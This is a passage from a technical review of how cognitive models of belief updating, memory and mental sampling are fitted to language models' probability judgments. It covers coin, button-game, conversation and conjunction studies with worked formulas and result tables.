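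Both kinds of distortion limit how confident the observer can become. With λ at +0.3 or −0.3, the weights never add up to more than 3.86, so even an endless run of red balls raises the belief to only 0.963. If the draws then change from red to blue, the leaky accumulator gives the red balls less and less weight, and its belief follows the new evidence. With λ at −0.3, however, three red balls at the start have a combined weight of 2.29, while all later draws together can have at most 1.57, so no number of blue balls could reverse the belief.

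Applying a prior weight w_P below 1 at every update produces the same leak, with λ = −ln(w_P). The weights that Kawada and Kellis measured in arithmetic problems would correspond to a λ between 0.4 and 1.6, which is severe forgetting.

### How much forgetting is right

Some forgetting makes sense when the thing being estimated changes. The Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering, calculates how much. It assumes a hidden number that takes a random step between observations, with variance q, and observations that equal the number plus noise, with variance r. The filter keeps an estimate and a variance P, which expresses how unsure the estimate is. At each observation, it goes through four steps:

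P before = P after the last observation + q

K = P before / (P before + r)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

P after = (1 − K) × P before

The third line is a delta rule with K as its learning rate. K is close to 1 when the variance of the filter's estimate is much larger than the measurement variance, and close to 0 when it is much smaller. The table shows K for a measurement variance of 1 and a starting variance of 10.

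| Observation | Drift variance 0.5 | No drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With drift, the learning rate K settles at 0.5. The variance before each observation is then 1, the observation halves it, and the drift adds back 0.5. Without drift, K is nearly one divided by the number of observations, so it falls toward zero and the estimate is close to a plain average.

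An ordinary delta rule is therefore a Kalman filter whose gain has stopped changing. The learning rate of 0.3 in the earlier urn example would be right for a quantity whose drift variance is about an eighth of the measurement variance. The two rules predict almost the same answers in a long, steady session, so a researcher needs the first few trials, or a point where the noise changes, to tell them apart.

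*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) fitted the Kalman filter and two simpler observer models to the answers of nine language models. In tasks from psychophysics, the study of how people judge physical quantities, the language models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the distance between the ends of a winding path, and the length of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, an image, or both. The prompt also included earlier trials with the model's own answers.

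The linear observer's estimate is a linear function of the true value. The static Bayesian observer averages the true value with a fixed prior expectation, weighting each by its precision (the inverse of its variance). In the Kalman filter, the expectation changes from trial to trial. People's estimates in such tasks drift toward the middle of the range they have seen, and some of the language models' estimates did too. The static Bayesian observer best fitted Llama 4 Maverick's judgments of line length, and the Kalman filter best fitted GPT-5 Mini in one condition.

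Ma and colleagues did not rest their conclusions on these fits. One reason is that a linear observer with no prior can produce exactly the same estimates as the static Bayesian observer. For example, if the prior has a weight of 0.2, the Bayesian observer's estimates lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.8, which the linear observer can match. Very accurate models are also a problem because their answers show no pull toward the middle for any rule to explain. Ma and colleagues also point out that a more complicated rule of thumb might fit the answers from one condition better than the Bayesian observer, even if the rule had nothing to do with uncertainty.

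So they changed the conditions and checked whether the fitted prior weight rose when a Bayesian observer's would. They told the model in words that the data were noisy, gave it the range of earlier values, blurred the images by a constant or growing amount, or lengthened the record to 20 trials. They scored each change in each of three tasks +1 if the prior weight rose or stayed the same and −1 if it fell, but 0 if it ended above 0.9, because the model's answers then barely depended on the stimulus.

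Summed over the tasks, the scores were 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini and 10.9 for Llama 4 Maverick, out of a possible 15. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came next with 6.8 and 6.5. Fifteen coin tosses, each scored +1 or −1, would typically total within about 4 points of zero, so the four models with totals below 4 show no clear tendency. One of the five changes is also a weak test, because the prompt that described the noise told the model to "behave like a Bayesian observer". A higher prior weight might only mean that the model followed that instruction.

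The score doesn't depend on the size of a shift, so a high score does not mean that a model weighs its information well. GPT-5 Mini estimated path distances from text with 1% of the error of a constant guess, and from images with 20%. When it had both, it should have almost ignored the image, but the image still affected its answers.

When the prompt stated the range of earlier values, the evidence for trial-by-trial updating fell sharply. A deliberately misleading range also made the estimates worse. The models had apparently used the sequence of trials to work out what values to expect, and relied on it much less once the prompt gave them the range.

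### Coins that change halfway

Gupta and colleagues found in their coin experiments that models had wrong priors but made broadly Bayesian updates. They also tested a coin whose bias changed, with heads on 75% of the first 50 flips and 25% of the next 50. After every flip, they read the probability of heads from each model's token probabilities, and they fitted a Bayesian filter that discounts old flips. The filter keeps counts of heads and tails. At each flip it multiplies both counts by a factor γ, then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. Its estimate of the probability of heads is the share of heads in the total. The factor γ is e^(−λ), so a γ of 1 means no forgetting.

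The total of the two counts soon settles at 1/(1 − γ), the number of flips' worth of evidence behind the estimate. From then on, each flip moves the estimate by 1 − γ times the prediction error, as in a delta rule. The discounted Bayesian filter and the delta rule therefore make the same predictions after the first few flips, so a good fit of the filter can't show that the language model is Bayesian.

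| Model | γ | λ | Flips' worth of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.13 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 0.76 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.18 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.37 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.09 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models trained to follow instructions generally forget faster, but they compared only three pairs of models, and the Mistral pair shows the opposite. At the lowest values of γ, the model's behavior is hard to interpret as estimation. With a γ of 0.31, each flip closes 69% of the gap between the estimate and the latest outcome, so the model mostly predicts that the last flip will repeat. A model that copied the latest word in a list would make much the same predictions.

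Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, applied the same design to the same three model families, using a loaded die and numbers drawn around a hidden mean. The favoured face or the mean changed after 50 observations. Every fitted γ was again below 1. Their filter discounts the observations but leaves a uniform prior intact, whereas the filter from Gupta and colleagues also discounts the prior. The same answers would therefore give somewhat different values of γ in the two studies.

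Zhang and colleagues argue that language models are competent "discounted updaters" because the models' predictions were close to those of the best-fitting filter. The distance between the two was usually less than 13% of a total that also included the filter's distance from the true probabilities. But this comparison mostly shows that the filter had trouble tracking a process that changed abruptly. It doesn't test the filter against another explanation of the models' answers.

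Forgetting is not necessarily a mistake in these experiments, because the coin's bias really did change. A Bayesian who assumes a constant bias would put the chance of heads at about 0.50 after all 100 flips, twice the correct value. A better reference would be a change-point model, which assumes that the bias stays the same for a while and then jumps. It weights each possible time for the last jump by how well that time explains the flips. While the bias is stable, the model uses nearly all the evidence, and after a run of surprising flips it quickly drops the earlier ones.

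The two kinds of forgetting affect the estimate differently before the change. With a γ of 0.88, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.11. An observer that used all of the first 50 flips would have reduced this to about 0.06. None of Gupta, Zhang, Guiomar, Ma, Samanta or their colleagues fitted a change-point model. The coin data could help to show whether language models forget at a constant rate or respond to signs of change.

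The source of the forgetting is also unclear. One candidate is attention, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. Gupta and colleagues found almost no relationship between the attention a model paid to a group of flips and the quality of its estimate. Zhang and colleagues report a strong relationship for Llama 3.1 8B, in which more attention to past evidence went with a closer fit to the filter, but in their introduction they describe attention and fit as unrelated.

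### Four buttons and a final choice

Guiomar and colleagues fitted the most complete memory model so far, using a game that separates collecting evidence from using it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses a button between 2 and 15 times, seeing a colour after each press, and then names the biased button. Only this final answer earns or loses points. Up to three buttons are unavailable on any round, which helps distinguish a player who follows the evidence from one who repeats a favourite button out of habit, since the two behave alike while the favourite is available.

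The 46 people who completed the experiment each played 100 games in a live competition. Twenty-eight language models played at least 1,400 games per condition in a text version, and eight of them played at both low and high reasoning effort.

A red multiplies a button's odds against any other button by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. In one published game, button C had shown five reds and two greens, button A three reds and one green, and the others one of each. C had the most reds, but its two greens made it less probable than A, at 0.29 compared with 0.44. At low effort, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b answered C, and its reasoning included only the two reds C had shown at the start. At high effort, the model listed all 15 presses and answered A.

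However, the reasoning at high effort compared the share of reds, which was 3/4 for A and 5/7 for C, instead of using Bayes' rule. This method would rank a button with one red from one press above one with five reds from six, whereas Bayes' rule favours the second by about two to one. Such a model may still appear in a fit to have a near-perfect memory, because counting gives every press the same weight.

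The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one, and name the most likely button at the end. This strategy wins 41.7% of games with two presses, 83.4% with fifteen, and 67.8% on average. People won about 61%, and the best language models won a similar share.

Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall into two parts. They calculated how often a perfect observer would have won by making the final choice from the evidence the player had collected. The sampling loss is the gap between this rate and 67.8%, and the inference loss is the gap between this rate and the player's actual success rate. People had a sampling loss of 1.5 points and an inference loss of 5.8, while the eight models at high effort had an average sampling loss of 5.1 and an average inference loss of 2.9.

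Extended reasoning reduced the inference loss of these eight models by 10.9 points on average, but their sampling loss by only 3.0. Reasoning length doesn't explain this difference. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in a sampling round and 2,000 to 5,000 before a final choice, even though its sampling improved less. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people did, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance only for Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort.

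#### The behavioural model

To find out what lies behind these losses, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model that gives each button a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. During sampling, the score is

b(t) × memory + ln(preference) + k × (1 if pressed last) − θ × (1 if unavailable)

The terms work as follows.

- Memory is the accumulated log evidence for the button, with each press weighted according to λ. Guiomar and colleagues write this parameter as β.
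- The choice sharpness b(t) grows during the game. It is a gain, m, times the number of usable observations so far plus one, divided by the length of the game. Early presses are thus more exploratory.
- The preference term captures a liking for certain buttons whatever they have shown. Sampling and final choices each have their own set of preferences.
- The bonus k is perseveration, applied to the most recent valid press.
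- The penalty θ describes how well the player avoids buttons that are unavailable.

The final choice depends only on b × memory + ln(preference), where b is a fixed sharpness. If λ is zero and there are no preferences, a player with b = 1 would name each button in proportion to its probability. A last parameter accounts for invalid or missing answers.

Guiomar and colleagues first checked that the parameters have different effects. Starting from the values fitted to the optimal strategy, they changed one parameter at a time and simulated the result. Lowering the final sharpness raised the inference loss by 39 points and did not change the sampling loss. Lowering the gain or the penalty for unavailable buttons raised only the sampling loss, by 7 and 5 points respectively. A strongly positive or negative λ raised both losses, mostly the inference loss.

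They then simulated games from the fitted values and fitted the model to those games. This recovered the parameters well overall, except for λ in players who chose almost at random. The simulated games also reproduced the differences between players, with a correlation of 0.95 for inference loss and 0.75 for sampling loss.

The last check used games that were not used in the fit. For people, the optimal strategy and all 36 language-model conditions, the model predicted choices better than a baseline built from how often that player chose each button. The average gain in log-likelihood was 6.29 per game, but much of this could come from information about which buttons were available, which the baseline leaves out. Each button is available about half the time, so for a player who picks evenly among the available buttons, this information alone would add about 6.5 per game. The gain was 6.25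 even for Centaur 8B, a model trained on human choices, although the evidence had almost no effect on its fitted final choices. The test therefore confirms that the model as a whole predicts behaviour, but provides little evidence about the memory term. A comparison with the same model and λ fixed at zero would have been more informative.

#### What the fitted values mean

| Player | λ | Final sharpness b | Sampling gain m | Perseveration k |
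|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal strategy | 0.00 | 10.5 | 3.76 | 0.65 |
| People | 0.08 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, low effort | −0.04 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5, high effort | −0.01 | 2.06 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | −0.06 | 1.74 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | −2.34 | 0.25 | 2.04 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | −0.05 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

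At high effort, the models weighted all presses almost equally and acted on the result more decisively. People forgot slightly, with the influence of a press halving after about nine rounds. This estimate comes from a single fit to all 46 people, whose success ranged from about 37% to 77%, so it may not describe any one of them. The biggest remaining difference is in the sampling gain. People let the evidence guide their presses much more than the reasoning models did, although both fell well short of the optimum.

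Low effort did not always mean poor memory. GPT-5's λ was near zero at both low and high effort, while its final sharpness tripled at high effort. Across all the language models, final sharpness accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss. Memory mattered more for sampling loss, accounting for 27% of the variation.

The extreme λ of gpt-oss-20b at low effort should be interpreted cautiously. At −2.34, the second press has a tenth of the weight of the first and the third has a hundredth. But with a final sharpness of 0.25, memory hardly affects the final choice. Even an unbroken run of reds from one button would multiply the odds of choosing it by only 1.18. The estimate of λ must therefore come mainly from the sampling rounds, where it could reflect habit instead of memory. If a model finds red on its first press and keeps going back to that button, either a strong memory for early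 evidence or a lasting habit could explain it. The perseveration term covers only the latest press, and Sugawara and Katahira found in human data that this may not be enough to separate habit from learning.

The perseveration estimates also have problems. The optimal strategy has no habit of repeating choices, yet its fitted k is 0.65. It often returns to the same button because that button is still the most likely, and the perseveration bonus captures some of this repetition. The fit also restricted k to between 0.05 and 3, so it could not detect a tendency to switch, and 11 of the 36 language-model estimates are at the lower limit.

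Still, the results at high effort are hard to reconcile with the idea that forgetting is built into language models. The biased button stays the same throughout a game, so any discounting would be an error, and at this effort level all eight models had a λ between −0.06 and 0.01. Guiomar and colleagues also found signs of the fitted memory in the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b.

### Beliefs over a long conversation

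In the button game, a model's belief can only be inferred from its choices. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model for its belief after every turn. Their benchmark is unrelated to Ma and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Samanta and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's sequence of answers with a Bayesian reference where one existed, but did not fit a memory model.

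In the simplest task, the model was given 100 flips of a coin that came up heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and had to predict the next one. The probability it gave to heads served as its estimate of the coin's bias. Small models' estimates stayed too close to 50%. Large models distinguished the three coins better, but their estimates were often too close to 0% or 100%.

Samanta and colleagues describe this as over-updating, but the probability of an answer need not equal the belief behind it, as with the names of the urns. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian estimate is 0.745. A model could hold that estimate and still give heads a probability of 0.96 if it tripled the log-odds when answering. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, since the prompt in the multi-turn version included the running totals of heads and tails.

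The models, especially the small ones, also gave different answers to the same flips depending on whether the flips arrived one per turn or all in one prompt, so a λ fitted in one format may not carry over to the other.

In the second task, the model saw 50 film ratings from one user, with the titles removed. It had to work out which of four types the user belonged to (the hidden cause) and predict how they would rate another film, which depends on their type. The table gives the distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones, where 0 means identical and 100 means no overlap.

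| Model | User type | Rating of the new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user but further from the Bayesian prediction of the rating. Some gap was unavoidable, because the models saw only each type's average ratings while the reference used the full distributions. A model that puts most of its probability on one rating will also do badly on this measure, even if that rating is a good guess. When Samanta and colleagues told the models which type they had inferred, several predicted the ratings better. These models had inferred the type but failed to use it in their predictions, which is a failure that no memory parameter describes.

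The other two tasks revealed everyday stories piece by piece. In one, models judged whether the writers of 100 Reddit posts about personal conflicts were in the wrong. Some runs presented the story as a list of neutral segments, while in others a second language model played the writer and told the story in conversation. The models were more inclined to side with the writer in conversation. This bias was strongest early on, and as the story unfolded it shrank in the larger models but mostly persisted in the smaller ones.

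When the writer was at fault, most of the evidence for this came late, so primacy would favour the writer. But both formats revealed the facts in the same order, so primacy alone can't explain the difference between them. The models' own sympathetic replies stayed in the conversation and may have acted as extra early evidence. Fitting a model with both a constant bias toward the user and a memory parameter could test this.

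Conversation had a similar effect in the last task, judging the urgency of medical symptoms. When a simulated patient described the symptoms accurately in conversation, five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 points lower than when they read the same facts in a neutral list. The two largest models were not clearly affected.

### Training a model to keep updating

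Some models barely improve after the first piece of evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds, and learned after each round which flight the user preferred. The user's choices depended on hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. A Bayesian assistant that initially treated all 624 possible users as equally likely chose correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Human players improved from 39% to 47%.

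Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, where guessing would give 33%. Most other models gained only a few points, though Llama 3 70B rose from 45% to 58%. Giving the models 30 rounds or asking them to reason step by step did not help much. When accuracy plateaus after one round and is this close to guessing, a fit could not distinguish extreme primacy, in which the model stops updating after the first round, from a failure to learn anything from the choices.

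Qiu and colleagues then trained three models on example conversations. Some conversations used an assistant that always gave the right answer (oracle teaching), and others used the Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds.

| Model | Untrained | After oracle teaching | After Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
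| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Each pair gives the accuracy after one round and after five. The Bayesian assistant, though imperfect, was the better teacher for all three models. A likely reason is that its recommendations depend only on what the user has done so far, so a model can learn how to get from the evidence to the recommendation, whereas the oracle's early answers depend on preferences the conversation hasn't yet revealed. The training also improved recommendations of hotels and of real products in a web shop, though the training examples included neither.

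Better accuracy over five rounds implies that the trained models use more than one round of evidence, but doesn't show that they weight the rounds equally. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested this by shuffling the first four rounds in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The Bayes-trained version of Gemma agreed with the Bayesian assistant in 84% of cases, and the oracle-trained version did so in 69%. Shuffling changed neither figure significantly. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that both models are insensitive to the order of the evidence.

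Average agreement is a poor test of whether the order of rounds matters. If the flights in every round are random, a shuffled conversation is just another random conversation, so even a model that used only the latest round would agree with the assistant equally often before and after shuffling. A better test is to give a model the same conversation in two orders and count how often its recommendation changes. A λ fitted to those pairs would show whether early or late rounds count for more.

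The errors of the trained models are more informative. When the Bayes-trained model was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the assistant's last choice 17%. The oracle-trained model's errors followed the assistant's ranking less closely, at 48% and 26%. Both models were also more decisive than the assistant, as the large models were with coins. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains models to write out the teacher's beliefs as well as its choices, which would let researchers fit a memory model to stated beliefs.

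## Fitting models of noise and mental sampling

The updating rules considered so far predict one answer to each question and treat any difference between repeated answers as noise. Sampling models explain both this noise and the systematic errors as results of how a respondent counts a few remembered or imagined cases.

### Two ways to count cases

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed a model of human judgment called probability theory plus noise. Memory holds m episodes, each with a flag that records whether event A happened. To judge A, a person counts the flags but misreads each one with probability d. If A happened in a share p of the episodes, the average judgment is

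p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p(1 − 2d) + d

The average falls below p when p is high, because there are more positive flags to miss than negative flags to count by mistake. It rises above p when p is low, for the opposite reason.

The Bayesian Sampler, from Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, has no misreading. Someone who imagines throwing a ball at a coconut once, and sees the coconut fall, shouldn't conclude that every throw will succeed. The model therefore adds a prior count, k, to each side of the tally (this k has nothing to do with the perseveration bonus). With N samples, the average judgment is

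(Np + k) / (N + 2k)

The two formulas give the same averages whenever d = k/(N + 2k). For p = 0.9, N = 5, k = 1 and d = 1/7, both give 0.786. We also can't use average judgments to distinguish five samples with a prior count of 1 from fifty samples with a prior count of 10.

Under either model, a perfect Bayesian's reports can look distorted. After one red ball from the earlier urns, the belief is 0.70 but the average report is 0.643, which implies an evidence weight of 0.69. After four red balls, the belief is 0.967 but the average report is 0.834, which implies a weight of 0.48. An affine distortion towards 0.5 with χ = 2/7 gives the same average reports without any sampling.

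### Predictions that differ

The spread of repeated answers is more informative. In the original noise model, the person reads every flag in memory, so only the misreading is random and the variance is d(1 − d)/m for every event. Zhu and colleagues describe a version in which the person draws N episodes at random and then misreads some of them. If μ is the average judgment, the variances are

noise model with N episodes drawn: μ(1 − μ)/N

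Bayesian Sampler: [μ(1 − μ) − d(1 − d)]/N

The table gives the standard deviation of repeated answers for the values above, with ten flags in the last column.

| True p | Bayesian Sampler, N = 5 | Noise model, 5 episodes drawn | Noise model, all 10 flags read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.224 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.096 | 0.184 | 0.111 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.111 |

Asking about an event that is certain to happen therefore separates the models clearly. The Bayesian Sampler predicts an answer of 6/7, or 0.857, every time, while the noise models predict answers that vary. With these settings, the Bayesian Sampler can't produce an answer above 0.857 to any question, whereas a person who draws five episodes and misreads some would answer 1 about 30% of the time when p is 0.9.

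The two models predict different judgments of conditional probabilities, even on average. Suppose it is icy on 10% of days, frosty on 10%, and both on 8%, so the probability of ice given frost is 0.8. The Bayesian Sampler treats this like any other probability and gives 0.714. In the noise model, the person counts the episodes they read as frosty and finds the share they also read as icy. Because frost is rare, 60% of the episodes they read as frosty were not frosty, and the average judgment is about 0.38.

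Zhu and colleagues used this difference in an experiment where 59 people judged the probabilities of icy and frosty weather, and of normal and typical weather. The Bayesian Sampler best explained the average judgments of 40 people, and the noise model those of 18. Fits to individual answers were less clear, and the Bayesian Sampler did better only when the fit limited it to small samples. People's rounding of their answers may have affected this result. Zhu and colleagues also point out that if the noise model estimated conditional probabilities directly, its averages would match the Bayesian Sampler's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people handle conditional questions than about whether their answers involve misreading or a prior.

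Both models require an extra assumption for conjunctions. People sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone, though it can't be. If both judgments are subject to the same noise, the conjunction has the lower average rating and is rated higher only by chance. The noise model therefore assumes more misreading for conjunctions, and the Bayesian Sampler assumes fewer samples. For example, suppose A has a probability of 0.10 and the conjunction 0.09. With five samples for A and three for the conjunction, the average judgments are 0.214 for A and 0.254 for the conjunction, so people would typically rate the conjunction as more probable.

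### Testing answers against one another

Another test needs no correct answers and no repeated questions. Event A is either accompanied by B or not, so the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to the probability of A. In either model, each average judgment is (1 − 2d) times the true probability, plus d. For the two conjunctions minus A, this gives

(1 − 2d) × [P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A)] + d + d − d = d

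The bracket is zero, so the average is d instead of zero, or 0.143 in the running example. Extra noise for conjunctions would make it somewhat larger. In other combinations, the errors cancel. For example, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) has two positive and two negative terms, so it should average zero if the noise is the same for every term. Combinations with two more positive terms than negative ones should average 2d.

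*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested eight such identities on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. It used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about politics and society, such as whether Greece would have left the European Union. The models received each question in a separate call and replied with only a number.

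The pattern resembled the one in people. Identities with equal numbers of positive and negative terms averaged about zero, those with one extra positive term were above zero, and those with two extra were higher still. The larger model in each family had smaller deviations. But, as Zhu and Griffiths note, a respondent who gives the same number to every question produces a similar pattern. For example, always answering 0.5 makes the identity derived above equal 0.5. The identities therefore show that answers are pulled towards the middle, but sampling need not be the cause.

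Zhu and Griffiths also asked every question five times at a decoding temperature of 1. The variance followed an inverted U, highest for average answers near 0.5 and lower towards 0 and 1. This counts against the original noise model, which predicts a flat line, while both models in which people draw cases predict the curve. Many other models would predict it too, because answers between 0 and 1 can't have an average near 1 without clustering there. Five repeats give only a rough estimate of a variance, with a standard error of about 70% of the variance itself if the answers are normally distributed.

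Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler, although they acknowledge that their results fit both theories. They argue that predicting the next word amounts to implicit Bayesian inference about the process that produced the text. The probability of an event would be part of that process, and a prior over that probability would pull the answers towards the middle.

This account explains the pull better than it explains the variation, because the derivation treats the answer as the single most probable continuation, which would be the same every time. The derivation also has no step that corresponds to drawing N cases. Zhu and Griffiths did not estimate N or k, and they did not ask for conditional probabilities.

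### Conjunctions in newer models

The models they tested are now old, and newer ones make fewer conjunction errors. *OptimismBench* (2026) found these errors in 0 to 10% of items across five models, including Claude Opus 4.6. But the same models moved a probability the wrong way in 27 to 47% of items when the evidence grew stronger. A pull towards 0.5 cannot cause this error on average, because it shrinks differences without reversing them.

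Some of the remaining conjunction errors are too regular for a small-sample model. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked the decision model Jev whether it was more probable that a person had a certain occupation, or that the person had that occupation and belonged to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original task and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version, with an average confidence of about 95%. A respondent who drew a few new cases for each response would have answered the edited version correctly some of the time.

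Estimates made in the same context might reuse the same samples, which would make them more consistent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared separate calls with one joint call, using invented character sketches. It measured how far the probability given to a conjunction exceeded that of its less likely part. This excess was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher in separate calls for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reusing samples would explain this, but a model that sees all the statements together can also notice that a conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts.

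### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

A single inconsistent set of answers could be a slip that disappears when the questions are asked again. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates such slips from inconsistencies that persist. In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt lists how often some of them have been right before. Separate calls ask for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. The law of total probability links the answers, which should be

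0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The residual, r, is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the figure calculated from the model's other answers. Potash asked a subset of questions in three wordings. If the residuals for one question are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2, their mean is 0.2 and their variance is 0.09. Chance variation alone would produce a squared mean of 0.09/3, or 0.03, on average. Subtracting this from the observed squared mean, 0.04, leaves 0.01. Potash averages these differences over many questions and takes the square root to get the persistent residual.

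Four of the seven models had a persistent residual that was clearly above zero.

| Model | Mean absolute residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
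| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

Gemini and GLM look equally inconsistent in the first column, but GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, so averaging several answers would help. More of Gemini's inconsistency persists across wordings. Potash made only one call per wording, so "rewording noise" also includes any variation that would have appeared if the same wording had been repeated.

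The persistent errors mostly differed from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. Within every model, less coherent answers were also less accurate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Longer reasoning made no difference when Potash compared wordings of the same question.

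This test includes the conditional probabilities that Zhu and Griffiths left out, and the two sampling theories predict different results. In the noise model, average judgments obey the law of total probability exactly, because an episode that reads as "plant closes" also reads as either "careful" or "careless". The Bayesian Sampler pulls each answer towards 0.5 separately, which produces a residual. For the textile plant, with N = 5 and k = 1, the direct answer averages 0.362 and the calculated one 0.349, a residual of about 0.06 in log odds.

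The residual would be positive when the likelier kind of source is the one that makes closure more probable, and negative otherwise. Residuals could therefore vary from item to item even if the only distortion were a single pull towards 0.5. Potash reports the size of the variation, but not whether the signs follow this pattern. The pull can't be the full explanation, however. No combination of N and k gives a residual above about 0.07 for the textile plant, and every model was nearly exact on items of this type, where the prompt gave all the numbers. The large residuals came mainly from claims with several linked parts. For Haiku, they averaged 0.80 when the prompt described the sources only in words.

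### What could be a sample in a language model?

When a model answers "0.7", the software has drawn one number from a distribution over numbers rather than counted seven cases out of ten. Decoding randomness could still pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale. If the most probable answer is 0.95 and the remaining probability is spread over other numbers, the average of many answers will usually be lower than 0.95, because there is more room below it than above.

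Reading the token probabilities tests this explanation. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asked eight open-weight models for two-digit probabilities and calculated the exact average answer without sampling. For most of the models, the formula sums over all 100 possible pairs of digits:

average = (1/99) × Σ (two-digit number) × P(first digit) × P(second digit, given the first)

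Repeating the measurement changed the result by less than 0.005. The same probabilities give the variance of the answers and the most probable answer, so this method could replace the five repeats in the experiment by Zhu and Griffiths. If the most probable answers satisfied the identities but the averages did not, the spread of the token distribution would explain the bias. If neither satisfied them, the bias would be present before the software drew any token.

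Closed models make this difficult. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that most providers reveal probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, and that answers spanning several tokens need a chain of calculations. Setting the decoding temperature to 0 is not an adequate substitute, because answers can still vary between runs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found such variation and suggests that the way providers group requests may be one cause.

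The temperature also makes N hard to interpret. If a model gave identical answers at a temperature of 0, the fit would need infinitely many samples to explain the lack of variance, and an infinite prior count to keep the pull towards 0.5. Even at ordinary settings, some current models' answers vary little. *CogGym* (2026) found that ten runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a much narrower spread of answers than a group of people did. A large fitted N might therefore reflect the decoding software more than how the model reached its judgment.

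Written reasoning is a better candidate for a sample, because a model can consider different cases each time, and much of the variation that Smolin and Wilder measured came from the reasoning. But reasoning can also reduce variation. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models put numbers on words such as "impossible" and "possible". When they explained their answers first, every model whose numbers had varied a lot became more consistent, although several leading models became less consistent about "possible".

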